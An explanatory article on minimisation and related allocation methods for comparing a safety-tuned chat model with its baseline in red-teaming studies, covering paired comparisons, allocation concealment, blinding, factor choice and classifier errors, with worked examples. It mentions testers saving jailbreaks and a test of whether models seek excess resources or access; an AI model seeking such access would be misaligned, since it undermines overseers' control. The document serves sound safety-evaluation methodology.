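# Minimisation for allocating prompts and testers when comparing a safety-tuned model with its baseline

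## What does it mean to allocate prompts or testers to two models?

Minimisation is a rule for assigning each new participant in an experiment to a group. The experimenter counts the participants' characteristics in each group and puts the newcomer in the group that makes those counts most even across groups. Clinical researchers have used minimisation since the 1970s to compare treatments. A developer comparing two AI models faces the same decision whenever a prompt or tester can go to only one of them.

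Take a developer who has tuned a chat model to refuse dangerous requests and wants to know whether the tuning works. The measure is the harmful-response rate, meaning the share of conversations that end in a response that raters judge harmful. The developer still has the baseline model, which is the same model without the tuning. Hired testers will hold 120 conversations, trying in each to draw out something harmful. What a tester writes depends on the model's last reply, so nobody can replay a conversation on the other model and expect it to run the same way. (With ready-made prompts both models can answer the same ones. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), raters judged every model on the same 180 dialogues, which took differences between crowdworkers out of the comparison.)

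Each of the 120 conversations therefore needs an assignment. Trial statisticians call each side of the comparison an *arm*, so the safety-tuned model is one arm and the baseline model the other. The *unit* is whatever is assigned to an arm. Here it is a conversation, but it could be a prompt, a long agent task or a tester. Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*, assigned conversations: a clinician who opened a chat got one of two diagnostic models and might get the other one next time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned people: 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and each stayed in one arm, with language models or with only the ordinary internet. In the example, if the developer instead assigns each of 12 testers to one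 model for ten conversations, the experiment has 12 units rather than 120, and one unusually gifted tester can change the result.

A *factor* is a characteristic of the unit that the developer records before assignment and expects to affect the outcome. Examples are language, the tester's experience and harm category, since a model may comply with harmful requests more often on fraud than on weapons. Each factor has levels, and a *stratum* is one combination of levels of all the factors, such as fraud, English and new tester. Six harm categories, four languages and two levels of experience make 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 strata.

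Balancing should use the category recorded before assignment, even if the conversation later changes. A conversation that a tester entered as fraud may drift into malware, and someone will want to correct the record. *Minimization in randomized clinical trials* (Coart, Bamps and colleagues, 2023) advises keeping the original entry for balancing and storing the correction separately, because anyone who can change old entries can influence later assignments.

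### Coins, blocks and lists

The most basic method is *simple randomisation*, an independent coin toss for every unit. Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, acknowledge that no other method is more unpredictable. However, it can leave the arms uneven in size. Alyakin and colleagues used a fresh random draw for each conversation, and their 70 chats split 38 to 32. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven in about 55% of runs of 70 fair tosses. Beller, Gebski and Keech (2002), in *Randomisation in clinical trials*, expect tosses alone to give reasonably even numbers only in trials of 1,000 participants or more. Even a 60–60 split of the developer's conversations could still put most of the fraud attempts in one arm.

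Randomising in blocks gives both models the same number of conversations by the end of each block. A block of four has two conversations with the tuned model (T) and two with the baseline (B), in one of six possible orders: TTBB, TBTB, TBBT, BTTB, BTBT and BBTT. A program picks one order at random for the next four conversations, then picks again for the following four.

To make the arms alike in kind as well as in number, the developer can use *stratified blocked randomisation*, which means a separate random list of such blocks for each stratum. A new fraud conversation in English with a new tester takes the next entry on the list for that combination. As Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out, stratification needs some restriction inside each stratum to be effective. Without it, 48 separate series of coin tosses are no more even than one long series. Guideline 12 of *Principles and Guidelines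 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends blocks within strata for studies with fewer than 500 participants, after researchers have measured AI literacy and domain expertise. However, it covers experiments that give or deny people access to an AI system, not the assignment of prompts to two models.

The developer's 120 conversations, spread over 48 strata, average two and a half per stratum, so most lists stop partway through a block. If a stratum receives one conversation, either model is equally likely to get it. If it receives two, both go to the same model a third of the time. Each list is independent of the others, so several of the English lists can by chance assign more conversations to the same model, leaving the arms with different shares of English.

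Trial statisticians met this difficulty half a century ago. Cancer trials, for instance, often have a modest number of patients and many characteristics that affect survival. Pocock and Simon, in *Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors* (1975), wrote that permuted blocks within strata "prove inadequate" once the number of strata approaches the sample size. Altman and Bland, in *Treatment allocation by minimisation* (2005), likewise wrote that stratifying on several variables is not effective in small trials.

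Taves (1974), in *Minimization*, and Pocock and Simon, a year later, independently proposed this remedy. Pocock and Simon described a family of methods, and Taves's version is its simplest member, according to the review *The method of minimization for allocation to clinical trials*. *Minimisation* assigns each new unit to the arm that leaves the factors most even between arms, given all earlier assignments, rather than using lists drawn up in advance.

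Minimisation is designed to balance the arms only within each level of each factor taken singly, which is called *marginal balance*. The arms should hold similar numbers of English conversations and similar numbers of fraud conversations, but English conversations about fraud with a new tester need not be split evenly. The developer then has 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 levels to keep even instead of 48 strata, and the levels are well filled, with an average of 20 conversations for each harm category, 30 for each language and 60 for each grade of experience.

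Statisticians have never fully agreed on whether minimisation counts as randomisation. The review calls it "largely nonrandom". Hróbjartsson and colleagues class it as a restricted form of randomisation, but acknowledge that it lacks the theoretical basis for removing bias from unrecorded factors.

### Two ways to get the wrong answer

Suppose the tuning has no effect, and both models give a harmful response in 30% of fraud conversations and 10% of all others. Each model is allocated 50 of 100 conversations. Forty of the 100 concern fraud, and by chance 15 of these go to the tuned model and 25 to the baseline. The expected harmful-response rates are then 16% for the tuned model and 20% for the baseline, so the tuning appears to have cut harmful responses by a fifth.

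This is *accidental bias*, an error in one experiment's result that arises because chance left the arms unlike each other. If a computer shuffles the 100 conversations into two arms of 50, the fraud cases will be split at least as unevenly as in the example, in one direction or the other, about one time in fifteen. According to Coart and colleagues, the imbalance biases the result only if three conditions all hold: the arms differ on some factor, the factor affects the outcome, and the analysis does not correct for it. So a developer who recorded the harm category can also correct the error afterwards in the statistics. Coart and colleagues still see reasons to prevent the imbalance: adjusted analyses are less straightforward and may be impossible in small trials, and readers grow suspicious when the analyst chose the adjustments after seeing the data.

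The other danger is that testers can bias the comparison if they can predict which model they will get next. For example, a tester who wants the safety tuning to look good, and who has worked out that the next conversation will go to the tuned model, might open with a mild prompt and save the best jailbreak (a prompt built to get past a model's refusals) for later.

*Selection bias* arises when someone chooses which units enter the experiment, or when they enter, based on the arm they expect. It can favour either model. For example, a tester who takes pride in breaking hardened models would save the best jailbreak for the tuned model and make the tuning look worse than it is. Running more conversations does not remove this bias, because the tester can keep choosing, whereas chance imbalances shrink relative to the size of the experiment as it grows. Statistical correction also helps less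 than it does with chance imbalances, because testers seldom record which jailbreak they think is strongest. The arms may therefore look perfectly balanced on harm category and language even when their prompts differ in strength.

Selection bias requires someone who can both predict the next assignment and influence who or what receives it. Forder, Gebski and Keech (2005), in *Allocation concealment and blinding*, note that even an investigator who knows the whole sequence does no harm if every eligible patient enters in order of arrival, as often happens in emergency departments. The counterpart in AI evaluation is a script that works through a set file of prompts in a fixed order. Nobody chooses which prompt comes next, so a predictable assignment doesn't cause selection bias. Human testers who decide what to try next do have that choice, so they can introduce bias if they can predict the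 assignment.

Minimisation is meant to reduce accidental bias. But any method that balances the arms, including blocking, makes the next assignment depend on earlier ones, so a tester who knows the earlier ones can try to guess the next one and exploit that. Whether minimisation is worth using to compare two models depends largely on the tradeoff between these two risks.

### Concealment and blinding

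*Allocation concealment* hides a unit's assignment from the person submitting it until the unit has irrevocably entered the experiment. Without it, a tester can pick the prompt to suit the model. *Blinding* keeps testers or raters from knowing the arm after assignment. A tester who knows the arm may push harder during the conversation, and a rater may read an ambiguous answer more kindly because it came from the tuned model. Medical researchers often confuse concealment with blinding, as Schulz and Grimes noted in an article on concealment (2002) and in its companion, *Blinding in randomised trials* (2002).

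An evaluation can conceal allocation without blinding participants. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician draw the assignments and load them into a database that hid the arms from study staff. They also randomised all 153 participants in a single batch, so nobody could hold a person back to get a more convenient assignment. They could not blind participants, who would know whether they were using a chatbot. Instead, they blinded the outcome assessment by coding the samples and mixing them across arms before testing.

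Conversely, a developer might strip every model name from the transcripts before raters see them, but keep the list of coming assignments in a shared folder that the testers can open. Selection bias can then still affect the comparison, even though the raters are blind. Forder and colleagues argue that an open trial with sound concealment and blinded assessment may be more reliable than a double-blind trial whose concealment failed.

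In medicine, Schulz and Grimes cite four empirical investigations in which trials with inadequate or unclear concealment gave estimates of effect up to 40% larger than trials with adequate concealment. Part of that gap may come from general sloppiness, since a team careless about concealment is probably careless elsewhere, and the figure is little guide to the size of the problem in a model evaluation. The anecdotes apply more readily there. Schulz and Grimes report physicians who held sealed envelopes up to a hot lamp in the radiology department, and investigators who rang the central office, asked for the next several assignments at once and got them. Some meant to sabotage the result, but others did not understand the harm or could not resist the puzzle. Red-teamers are probably at least as curious, since their job is to find ways round safeguards.

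It is also not enough for the developer to hide the list. Berger (2005) argued that envelopes and similar devices stop people from seeing future assignments but not from predicting them, so concealment is a matter of degree. Berger was replying to Forder and colleagues, who had written that every randomised trial can achieve concealment. In blocks of four, someone who knows the block size and the past assignments can always predict the last assignment in a block. They can also predict the third if the first two are the same, which happens in a third of blocks. Coart and colleagues calculate that this makes one assignment in three predictable.

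Predicting the next assignment in this way requires knowing which arm earlier units went to, so weak blinding can undo concealment. Blinding is likely to be weak when one model refuses more often than the other or refuses in a recognisable way. The clinicians in the trial by Alyakin and colleagues did not know which model they were talking to, but one of the two, GPT-4o, tended to give longer and broader lists of diagnoses, and an attentive user could perhaps have learned to tell them apart. Because the trial used simple randomisation, this would not have helped the user guess the next assignment.

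## When can the two models not simply answer the same prompts?

A developer with a fixed set of prompts has no allocation problem. Both models answer every prompt, each time in a fresh session, and the developer compares the two answers to each prompt. Statisticians call this a *paired comparison*. Because both arms contain the same prompts, they match on harm category, language and even unrecorded factors, such as how cunning the wording is. Minimisation can only aim to make the arms similar on recorded factors.

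### The variance of a paired comparison

Score a response 1 if raters judge it harmful and 0 if they do not. For a prompt drawn at random, let A be the baseline's score and B the tuned model's score. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. If the models answer separate sets of prompts, it is zero, so the last term is zero too. If they answer the same prompts, it is usually positive, because a strong jailbreak tends to work on both models, and subtracting it makes the estimate more precise.

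Suppose the baseline gives a harmful response to 20% of prompts and the tuned model to 10%, and every prompt that gets a harmful response from the tuned model also gets one from the baseline. A score that is 1 with probability *r* and 0 otherwise has variance *r*(1 − *r*), so Var(A) = 0.16 and Var(B) = 0.09. The covariance is the share of prompts that get harmful responses from both models minus the product of the two rates, or 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.08. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 without pairing and 0.25 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.09 with pairing. With 200 responses per arm, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is √(0.25/200), about 3.5 percentage points, without pairing and √(0.09/200), about 2.1 points, with pairing. To reach 2.1 points without pairing, the developer would need about 560 responses from each model.

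This example favours pairing because every prompt that breaks the tuned model also breaks the baseline. If the two models' failures are unrelated, 2% of prompts break both, the covariance is zero and the standard error is 3.5 points with or without pairing. Pairing can also make the estimate slightly less precise. If the tuning fixes every old failure but introduces new ones, so that no prompt breaks both models, the covariance is −0.02 and the standard error rises to 3.8 points. That pattern would be unusual for a model and its tuned version, and the developer can check for it by counting the prompts that broke both.

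### How much pairing gains in practice

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out the paired standard error for language-model evaluations. Mandujano Reyes's *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extended it to more than two models and tried it on six small open models that answered the same 1,497 exam questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but 5 of the 15 possible comparisons were statistically significant with or without it. Only 3 remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

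Miller also considered clustered questions, such as several about one reading passage. Mandujano Reyes reports that ignoring the clusters understated the standard error by up to a factor of three on the benchmarks Miller examined. Red-teaming prompts have the same problem, even when the comparison is paired, because ten variants of one jailbreak template carry less information than ten different jailbreaks.

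*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports the broadest measurements, covering more than 100,000 pairs of models. For models of similar accuracy, the variance of the paired difference was usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. Without pairing, the variance of the difference would be about twice as large, so pairing reduced it about as much as doubling the number of questions would.

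Pairing removes only the noise that comes from the questions. A model may also answer the same question differently each time, and the two models' random variation does not cancel. Sampling several answers per question and averaging them reduces this variation. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with a model that solves half of them. Without pairing or averaging, two models must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated sampling is also useful to a developer measuring harmful responses, because a single try will usually miss a jailbreak that works one time in ten.

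All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. On outputs that people must grade, the gain from pairing varies a great deal. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used six sets of human-rated machine translations to compare giving two systems the same sentences with giving them different ones. Using different sentences raised the variance by 16% on average for English to Chinese and by 181% for English to Russian. Pairing was better for at least 98% of system pairs in every set, but its advantage depends on the covariance, which nobody knows before collecting some data.

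*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) paired the answers of models before and after fine-tuning to see whether they had become less safe. One set of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, tested whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needed. At best, this set could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points. A set of 35 plainly harmful requests, with no paraphrases, could not reliably detect shifts smaller than 11 to 23 points, even with pairing. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reducing the smallest detectable shift from 15 points to 5 would take nine times as many requests, or 315. As in Wang's data, most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The automated scorer contributed little, so adding questions would have helped more than improving the scorer.

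Kaplan's results also show that identical prompts are not enough for a fair comparison. One model trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful was about 1 point less aligned than its control when it reasoned before answering, and 30 points less aligned with reasoning switched off. The unmodified model's scores also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. The developer should therefore run both models with the same settings and, where possible, side by side on the same server.

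### Where pairing breaks down

The main obstacle is the human testers. Wang points out that a language model can answer the same question repeatedly and independently, but a person remembers the first attempt. A tester who has spent an hour breaking the baseline will then attack the tuned model with everything that worked. If every tester starts with the baseline, the tuned model faces better-prepared attackers and looks worse than it is.

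The developer could have half the testers start with each model, which spreads the effect of learning across both arms. But deciding which testers start with which model is another allocation problem. Testers may also learn more from one model than the other. A permissive model shows them what a full harmful answer looks like and which phrasings produce it, which probably helps them more with the second model than an hour of refusals would.

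A person's earlier work can also change what the comparison measures. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether an Amazon model helped non-experts plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. A second group only planned without it, and a third planned with it from the start. The researchers could compare each person's revised plan with their original, and also compare plans written from scratch by separate groups with and without the model. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions. Help with revising a plan evidently differs from help with writing one, so a developer who wants to measure help with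 writing needs separate groups.

*Live conversations* can be paired only at the opening prompt, because a conversation replayed on the second model would soon stop making sense. Replaying a conversation with the baseline would also favour the tuned model, since the tester had fitted the attack to the baseline's weaknesses. An automated tester avoids some of these problems, because the developer can wipe its memory, give it the same goal and run it against each model in turn. The conversations will still diverge, so the covariance is likely to be smaller than with identical prompts, but each goal appears once in each arm.

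*Real users* arrive with a need and usually ask about it once. A service can show them both models' answers side by side and let them choose. This works for judging a single reply, but not for harm that might build up over weeks of use, because a user cannot go through the same weeks once with each model.

*Long agent tasks* are expensive, and it may seem wasteful to run each one twice. But for a fixed budget of 100 runs the choice is between 50 tasks on both models and 100 tasks on one model each. Both plans give 50 runs per arm, and the first has the smaller standard error whenever the covariance is positive. The second covers more tasks, which matters to someone hunting for new kinds of failure, but it is the worse way to measure a difference. Tasks are often scarce as well: Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000, and one well-known set has fewer than 100.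 The stronger reason against pairing is that some tasks cannot be reset. An agent that emails real people or repairs a live system changes the situation the second model would meet. (METR, an evaluation group, assigned software developers' real tasks one by one to be done with or without AI.)

*Secret prompts* may also be usable only once. When an outside evaluator sends an unpublished jailbreak to a company's model, the company may see it and block it before the evaluator tests the second model. Sending it to both models at the same time avoids this. If the owner of the prompts allows only one submission of each, the evaluator must assign each prompt to one of the two models.

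### How AI studies have assigned people

Most trials with people have compared using a model with using none, whereas the developer needs to compare two models. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of how much AI access improves people's performance. In 15 of the studies, researchers randomised participants to either language model access or a control group. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Only three had more than 1,000, the size at which Beller and colleagues expect coin tosses alone to give reasonably even groups. The sample is small and came largely through recommendations, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so it may not represent the companies' own trials.

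Anthropic has run several small controlled trials in which participants drafted a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 participants. Suppose 6 of 20 participants have useful laboratory training. A random split into two groups of ten puts at least five of those six in the same group about one time in seven, and that imbalance could easily outweigh the model's effect. This kind of trial also measures only how much a model without safeguards helps people who already have the internet. To measure how much the safeguards reduce that help, researchers need a group that uses the same model with its safeguards on.

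OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* describes an earlier trial with the same basic contrast, in which researchers randomly assigned participants to the internet alone or to the internet plus GPT-4. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, later applied the design to hacking. It gave 157 participants a series of challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without. On the easiest full attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, though the effects on full attacks were generally not statistically significant. If the benefit does differ that much, skill is a factor worth balancing. Half of those with AI access also had requests refused, which would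 weaken the blinding in a comparison of a tuned model with its baseline.

A few studies have assigned people to different models or different versions of one. The largest is a month-long trial of ChatGPT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which randomly allocated participants to nine conditions, combining three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of daily task. Two of the versions used the same voice mode but had different instructions, one set for an engaging personality and the other for a more distant one. This is close to the developer's problem, since the researchers changed the behaviour of one product and looked for harms such as loneliness and emotional dependence. They could not pair the versions on the same prompts, because the outcome was how each person felt after 28 days.

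Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, with an average of 109 per condition and a minimum of 99. The similar group sizes are somewhat reassuring, but the groups could still differ in kind if one version led lonelier people to quit and another led busier people to quit, which no allocation method can prevent. Participants' state at the start predicted their state at the end, so it is a natural factor to balance in a trial like this.

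Anthropic's *Project Deal* compared two models more directly. Claude agents negotiated sales on participants' behalf, and in two of the four runs each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model than the one used in the other runs. Random assignment doesn't make the arms independent here, because a better deal for one agent can mean a worse deal for another, which may be using the other model. Paskov and colleagues list such interference among the main difficulties of trials with AI, where it usually happens because control participants get access to a chatbot. Red-teamers who share jailbreaks with each other would also cause interference.

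The diagnostic trial by Alyakin and colleagues shows how imprecise a small experiment can be without pairing. Clinicians opened 70 chats over 92 days, during which their department saw 959 consultations. They approved 41% of the specialist model's first answers and 58% of GPT-4o's. The difference has a standard error of about 12 points and was not statistically significant.

The researchers could not have paired those approvals without showing each clinician two answers. They could have paired the other main outcome, diagnostic accuracy, because each chat opened with an image and a one-line summary, and GPT-4o later checked the model's list against the patient's actual diagnosis without a clinician. Had both models answered all 70 openings, the standard error for accuracy would have fallen from about 12 points to about 8 even if the two models' outcomes were unrelated, and further if they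 were positively correlated. A red-teaming study could split its outcomes in the same way, by having both models answer every opening prompt in a separate test and assigning the live conversations at random.

Alyakin and colleagues also kept the same version of their model throughout, which protected the comparison, although parallel experiments suggested that longer training would improve the model. Paskov and colleagues report that models often change while a study is running. When that happens, units that enter early and late face different versions of the model, even within the same arm, and even allocation does not correct for this.

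Of these studies, the one by Gupta and colleagues comes closest to the aim of minimisation. They had 527 participants across the four weapon domains, which left only 35 to 49 in each group within a domain. Before assigning participants, they asked each person about their experience with language models, and they tried to give all three groups roughly equal proportions of people at each experience level. They do not name their method, and none of these studies reports using minimisation.

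## How does minimisation choose an arm?

Minimisation needs only a running count of how many earlier units at each factor level went to each arm. Suppose the developer has run 24 red-teaming sessions, each a single conversation, and recorded three factors before each one began. The counts so far are:

| Factor | Level | Tuned model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Cyber | 4 | 2 |
| | Fraud | 3 | 3 |
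| | Self-harm | 2 | 4 |
| | Other | 3 | 3 |
| Language | English | 8 | 9 |
| | Other | 4 | 3 |
| Tester | New | 7 | 5 |
| | Experienced | 5 | 7 |

In the 25th session, a new tester will ask for help with a cyberattack in a language other than English. Taves's rule, with the random element that later users added in step 5, runs as follows:

1. Read the new session's level on each factor: cyber, other language, new tester.
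2. For each arm, add up the earlier sessions at those levels. The tuned model has 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 and the baseline has 2 + 3 + 5 = 10. (An earlier session that shares two levels with the new one counts twice, so these sums are not numbers of sessions.)
3. Make the arm with the smaller sum the preferred arm. Here it is the baseline.
4. If the sums are equal, toss a fair coin.
5. Otherwise, assign the session to the preferred arm with probability *p* and to the other arm with probability 1 − *p*.
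6. Add the session to the counts before the next one arrives.

Taves always followed the preference, so *p* was 1 and only ties involved chance. According to Rosenberger and Sverdlov's *Handling Covariates in the Design of Clinical Trials* (2008), Pocock and Simon investigated *p* = 3/4. Altman and Bland give 0.8 as an example, and Coart and colleagues consider 0.8 to 0.9 sensible. A lower *p* makes assignments harder to guess but leaves the arms less even.

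The same model can be the preferred arm for consecutive sessions. If the 25th session goes to the baseline and an identical one follows, the sums are 15 for the tuned model and 13 for the baseline, so the baseline is again the preferred arm. If that session also goes to the baseline, the sums for a third identical session are 15 and 16, and the tuned model becomes the preferred arm.

### Pocock and Simon's general form

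Ma, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *carat*, a guide to a software package of that name, write Pocock and Simon's rule as a total imbalance for each possible assignment:

G(*t*) = *w*₁*d*(D₁(*t*)) + *w*₂*d*(D₂(*t*)) + …, with one term per factor.

*t* is the arm under consideration. D₁(*t*) is the difference there would be between the two arms' counts at the new unit's level of factor 1 if the unit went to *t*. The function *d* turns that difference into a measure of imbalance, usually its absolute value or its square, and the weight *w*₁ sets how much factor 1 matters. The preferred arm has the smaller G.

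With equal weights and absolute differences, the example gives 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 if the session goes to the tuned model and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 if it goes to the baseline. Squared differences give 9 + 4 + 9 = 22 and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Both make the baseline the preferred arm, as the simple sums did.

The simple sums always agree with the squared differences on which arm to choose. Let D be the tuned model's current lead at one level. The squared difference becomes (D + 1)² if the new session goes to the tuned model and (D − 1)² if it goes to the baseline, a difference of 4D. The two totals therefore differ by four times the difference between the sums (22 − 2 = 4 × (15 − 10)). With absolute values instead of squares, each factor contributes 2 to the difference between the totals if the tuned model leads and −2 if it trails, so a lead of one session counts as much as a lead of ten.

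The two measures can therefore disagree. For an English fraud session with a new tester, the sums are 18 and 17, which favours the baseline, but the absolute differences total 4 whichever arm is chosen, so they tie. In an example from Coart and colleagues, the measures favour opposite arms because one arm has one more patient than the other on two factors and four fewer on the third. Pond (2011), in *Statistical issues in the use of dynamic allocation methods*, treats Taves's sum as equivalent to the absolute differences, but this example shows that they are not always equivalent. The choice matters little in practice, since Coart and colleagues report that simulations gave similar results for both, with perhaps a slight advantage for squares.

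Weights can also change the preferred arm. For an English cyber session with an experienced tester, the sums are 17 for the tuned model and 18 for the baseline. If harm category counts double, they become 21 and 20, which makes the baseline the preferred arm. However, none of the 50 actual trials that Coart and colleagues examined used weights, and in their experience good marginal balance doesn't require them.

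Rosenberger and Sverdlov complained that the 1975 paper neither discussed the effect of the weights nor proved that the procedure works as intended. Theorists have since supplied proofs of balance. For example, *A General (Non-Markovian) Framework for Covariate Adaptive Randomization* (Fang and Ma, 2026) shows that under minimisation with a random element, the marginal imbalances do not keep growing as more units enter, whereas with coin tosses they grow with the square root of the number of units.

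The arms can differ seriously even when marginal balance is perfect. Suppose each model gets six cyber and six fraud sessions, with half of each model's sessions in English. All the tuned model's cyber sessions could be in English and all the baseline's in other languages. If both models fail mainly on cyber requests in other languages, the baseline will look worse than it is. The developer can prevent this by treating harm category and language as one factor with 4 × 2 = 8 levels. Another option is Hu and Hu's extension, which Ma and colleagues include in their package. It adds two separately weighted terms to the rule, the squared imbalance within the new unit's stratum and the squared difference between the arms' total numbers.

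### Which factors to balance

A factor is worth balancing only if it predicts whether a session will end in a harmful response. For a factor with two levels, the error from an imbalance is the difference between the arms in the share of sessions at one level, times the difference between the levels in the rate of harmful responses. In the earlier fraud example, both differences were 20 percentage points, so the tuned model looked 4 points safer than it was.

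Useless factors enter the sums with the same weight as useful ones, so adding them can change the preferred arm. Coart and colleagues advise including only factors with a major effect on the outcome and keeping their number small, even though minimisation can handle many.

A developer cannot learn from the clinical literature which factors matter for a language model, so the best guide is data from earlier red-teaming of the baseline. *Harm category* and *language* are good candidates because the developer can record both before the session, but if testers choose the language, they gain some influence over the assignment. *Attack type*, such as role play or encoded text, probably predicts success too, but testers would have to commit to it before they learn which model they have.

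The *number of turns* is harder to use because the actual number depends partly on the assignment. A model that refuses may make a tester give up early or try for longer. The developer can therefore balance only the planned number, for instance whether the session allows one message or up to twenty.

For *tester skill*, the developer could use experience, past success rate or the tester's identity. Identity corresponds to the hospital in a medical trial, which 41 of the 50 trials included as a factor, some with hundreds of hospitals. Balancing on identity spreads each tester's sessions across both models, which accounts for stable differences in skill, but it also makes a tester's own assignments easier to guess.

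If there are many candidate factors, the developer can combine them into one score. Coart and colleagues did this for ovarian cancer, using earlier trials to estimate how age, tumour grade and three other characteristics affected survival. They divided patients into five groups by predicted outcome and used the group as a single factor in their simulations. A developer could likewise use old transcripts to predict how likely each planned attack is to break the baseline.

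### When a classifier gets the labels wrong

If the developer uses an AI classifier to assign harm categories or attack types, some labels will be wrong, which makes the balancing less effective. Suppose half of all sessions concern cyberattacks and the classifier mislabels one session in ten in each category. Even if both models get equal numbers of sessions with each label, a tenth of those sessions belong to the other category, and minimisation doesn't control how they are divided between the models. The variance of the imbalance in the true categories is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a random split into two equal arms. The typical imbalance is therefore √(0.09/0.25) = 60% as large as with no balancing on category. With 2% of labels wrong, it is 28% as large.

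Thomas (2023) reports in *A note on stratification errors in the analysis of clinical trials* that investigators typically enter 1–2% of strata wrongly, and entered up to 10% wrongly in one large trial with complex factors. A classifier could well do worse on jailbreaks, since attackers often disguise their requests.

Mislabelling does not by itself bias the comparison. Thomas simulated trials of 80 patients in which up to 15% of one stratum and 30% of the other had the wrong label. The estimated effect remained unbiased when the analysis used the corrected labels. Thomas also considered errors related to the outcome, as would happen if well-disguised jailbreaks were both harder to classify and more likely to work. Standard linear estimates were still unbiased, but the confidence intervals were wider than necessary.

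Thomas studied stratified blocks, but the same conclusion holds for minimisation when the arms have equal targets, because swapping the two models in any sequence of assignments gives an equally probable sequence. Before the experiment starts, each session therefore has an even chance of getting either model, whatever the labels. This argument fails if testers choose their sessions based on earlier assignments.

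The classifier must also use only information available before assignment, such as the opening prompt. Later corrections to its labels need similar care, because someone who has read a full answer containing malware is more likely to relabel the session as cyber than someone who has read a refusal.

Statisticians disagree about which labels to use in the analysis. Thomas recommends the corrected ones, whereas Coart and colleagues would adjust the main comparison using the original labels and use the corrected ones only for subgroup results. Thomas's advice seems better when the classifier makes many errors, provided that whoever corrects the labels cannot see the replies. Accurate labels should predict the outcome better, so adjusting for them removes more noise.

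### Continuous factors and prompt embeddings

Some factors are numbers rather than categories, such as prompt length or the predicted chance of a harmful response. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents a text so that similar texts have similar lists. Balancing embeddings might seem a way to make the arms alike in content without choosing categories.

The usual approach to a continuous factor is to cut it into bands and treat each band as a level. Zhao and Hu (2026), in *Discretization in covariate-adaptive randomization*, cite a survey of trials in leading medical journals that had cut 35 continuous factors into bands for randomisation, 31 of them into only two. Zhao and Hu prove that when a method balances the bands well, the remaining variance of the imbalance depends on how much the factor varies within each band. If a risk score is spread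 evenly over its range, two equal bands leave a quarter of the variance that coin tosses would leave, and five leave only 4%.

*Atkinson's optimal designs* avoid bands by choosing the arm that would make the estimated difference between the models most precise, assuming a linear model of the outcome. Code each past assignment as +1 for the tuned model and −1 for the baseline, then fit a linear regression of these values on the factors. Let *h* be the regression's prediction for the new session, which measures how far similar sessions have leaned towards the tuned model. In the randomised version, the new session goes to the tuned model with probability

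(1 − *h*)² / [(1 − *h*)² + (1 + *h*)²].

This is one half if *h* is 0 and about 0.31 if *h* is 0.2. Rosenberger and Sverdlov report simulations in which minimisation lost more information when factors were correlated, while the deterministic version of this design was insensitive to correlations. That could matter in red-teaming if, for example, experienced testers favour long conversations. But the regression has no unique solution until there are more sessions than factors, so 120 sessions are too few for an embedding of several hundred numbers.

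*Online balancing methods* can start with any number of factors. The developer keeps a running total, adding the embeddings of prompts sent to the tuned model and subtracting those of prompts sent to the baseline. When a new prompt arrives, the developer multiplies each number in its embedding by the matching number in the running total and adds up the products. If the result is positive, the baseline is preferred. Taves's rule is the special case in which each factor level has its own entry, 1 if the session has that level and 0 otherwise. For the 25th session the result is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, the difference between the sums of 15 and 10.

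Zhao and Hu suggest that this framework could handle high-dimensional data such as images, and text embeddings would fit it too. But most of an embedding describes topic and style, which may be of little use in predicting whether an attack works, and those numbers could outweigh the few that matter. A risk score predicted from the embedding is probably a better factor than the embedding itself.

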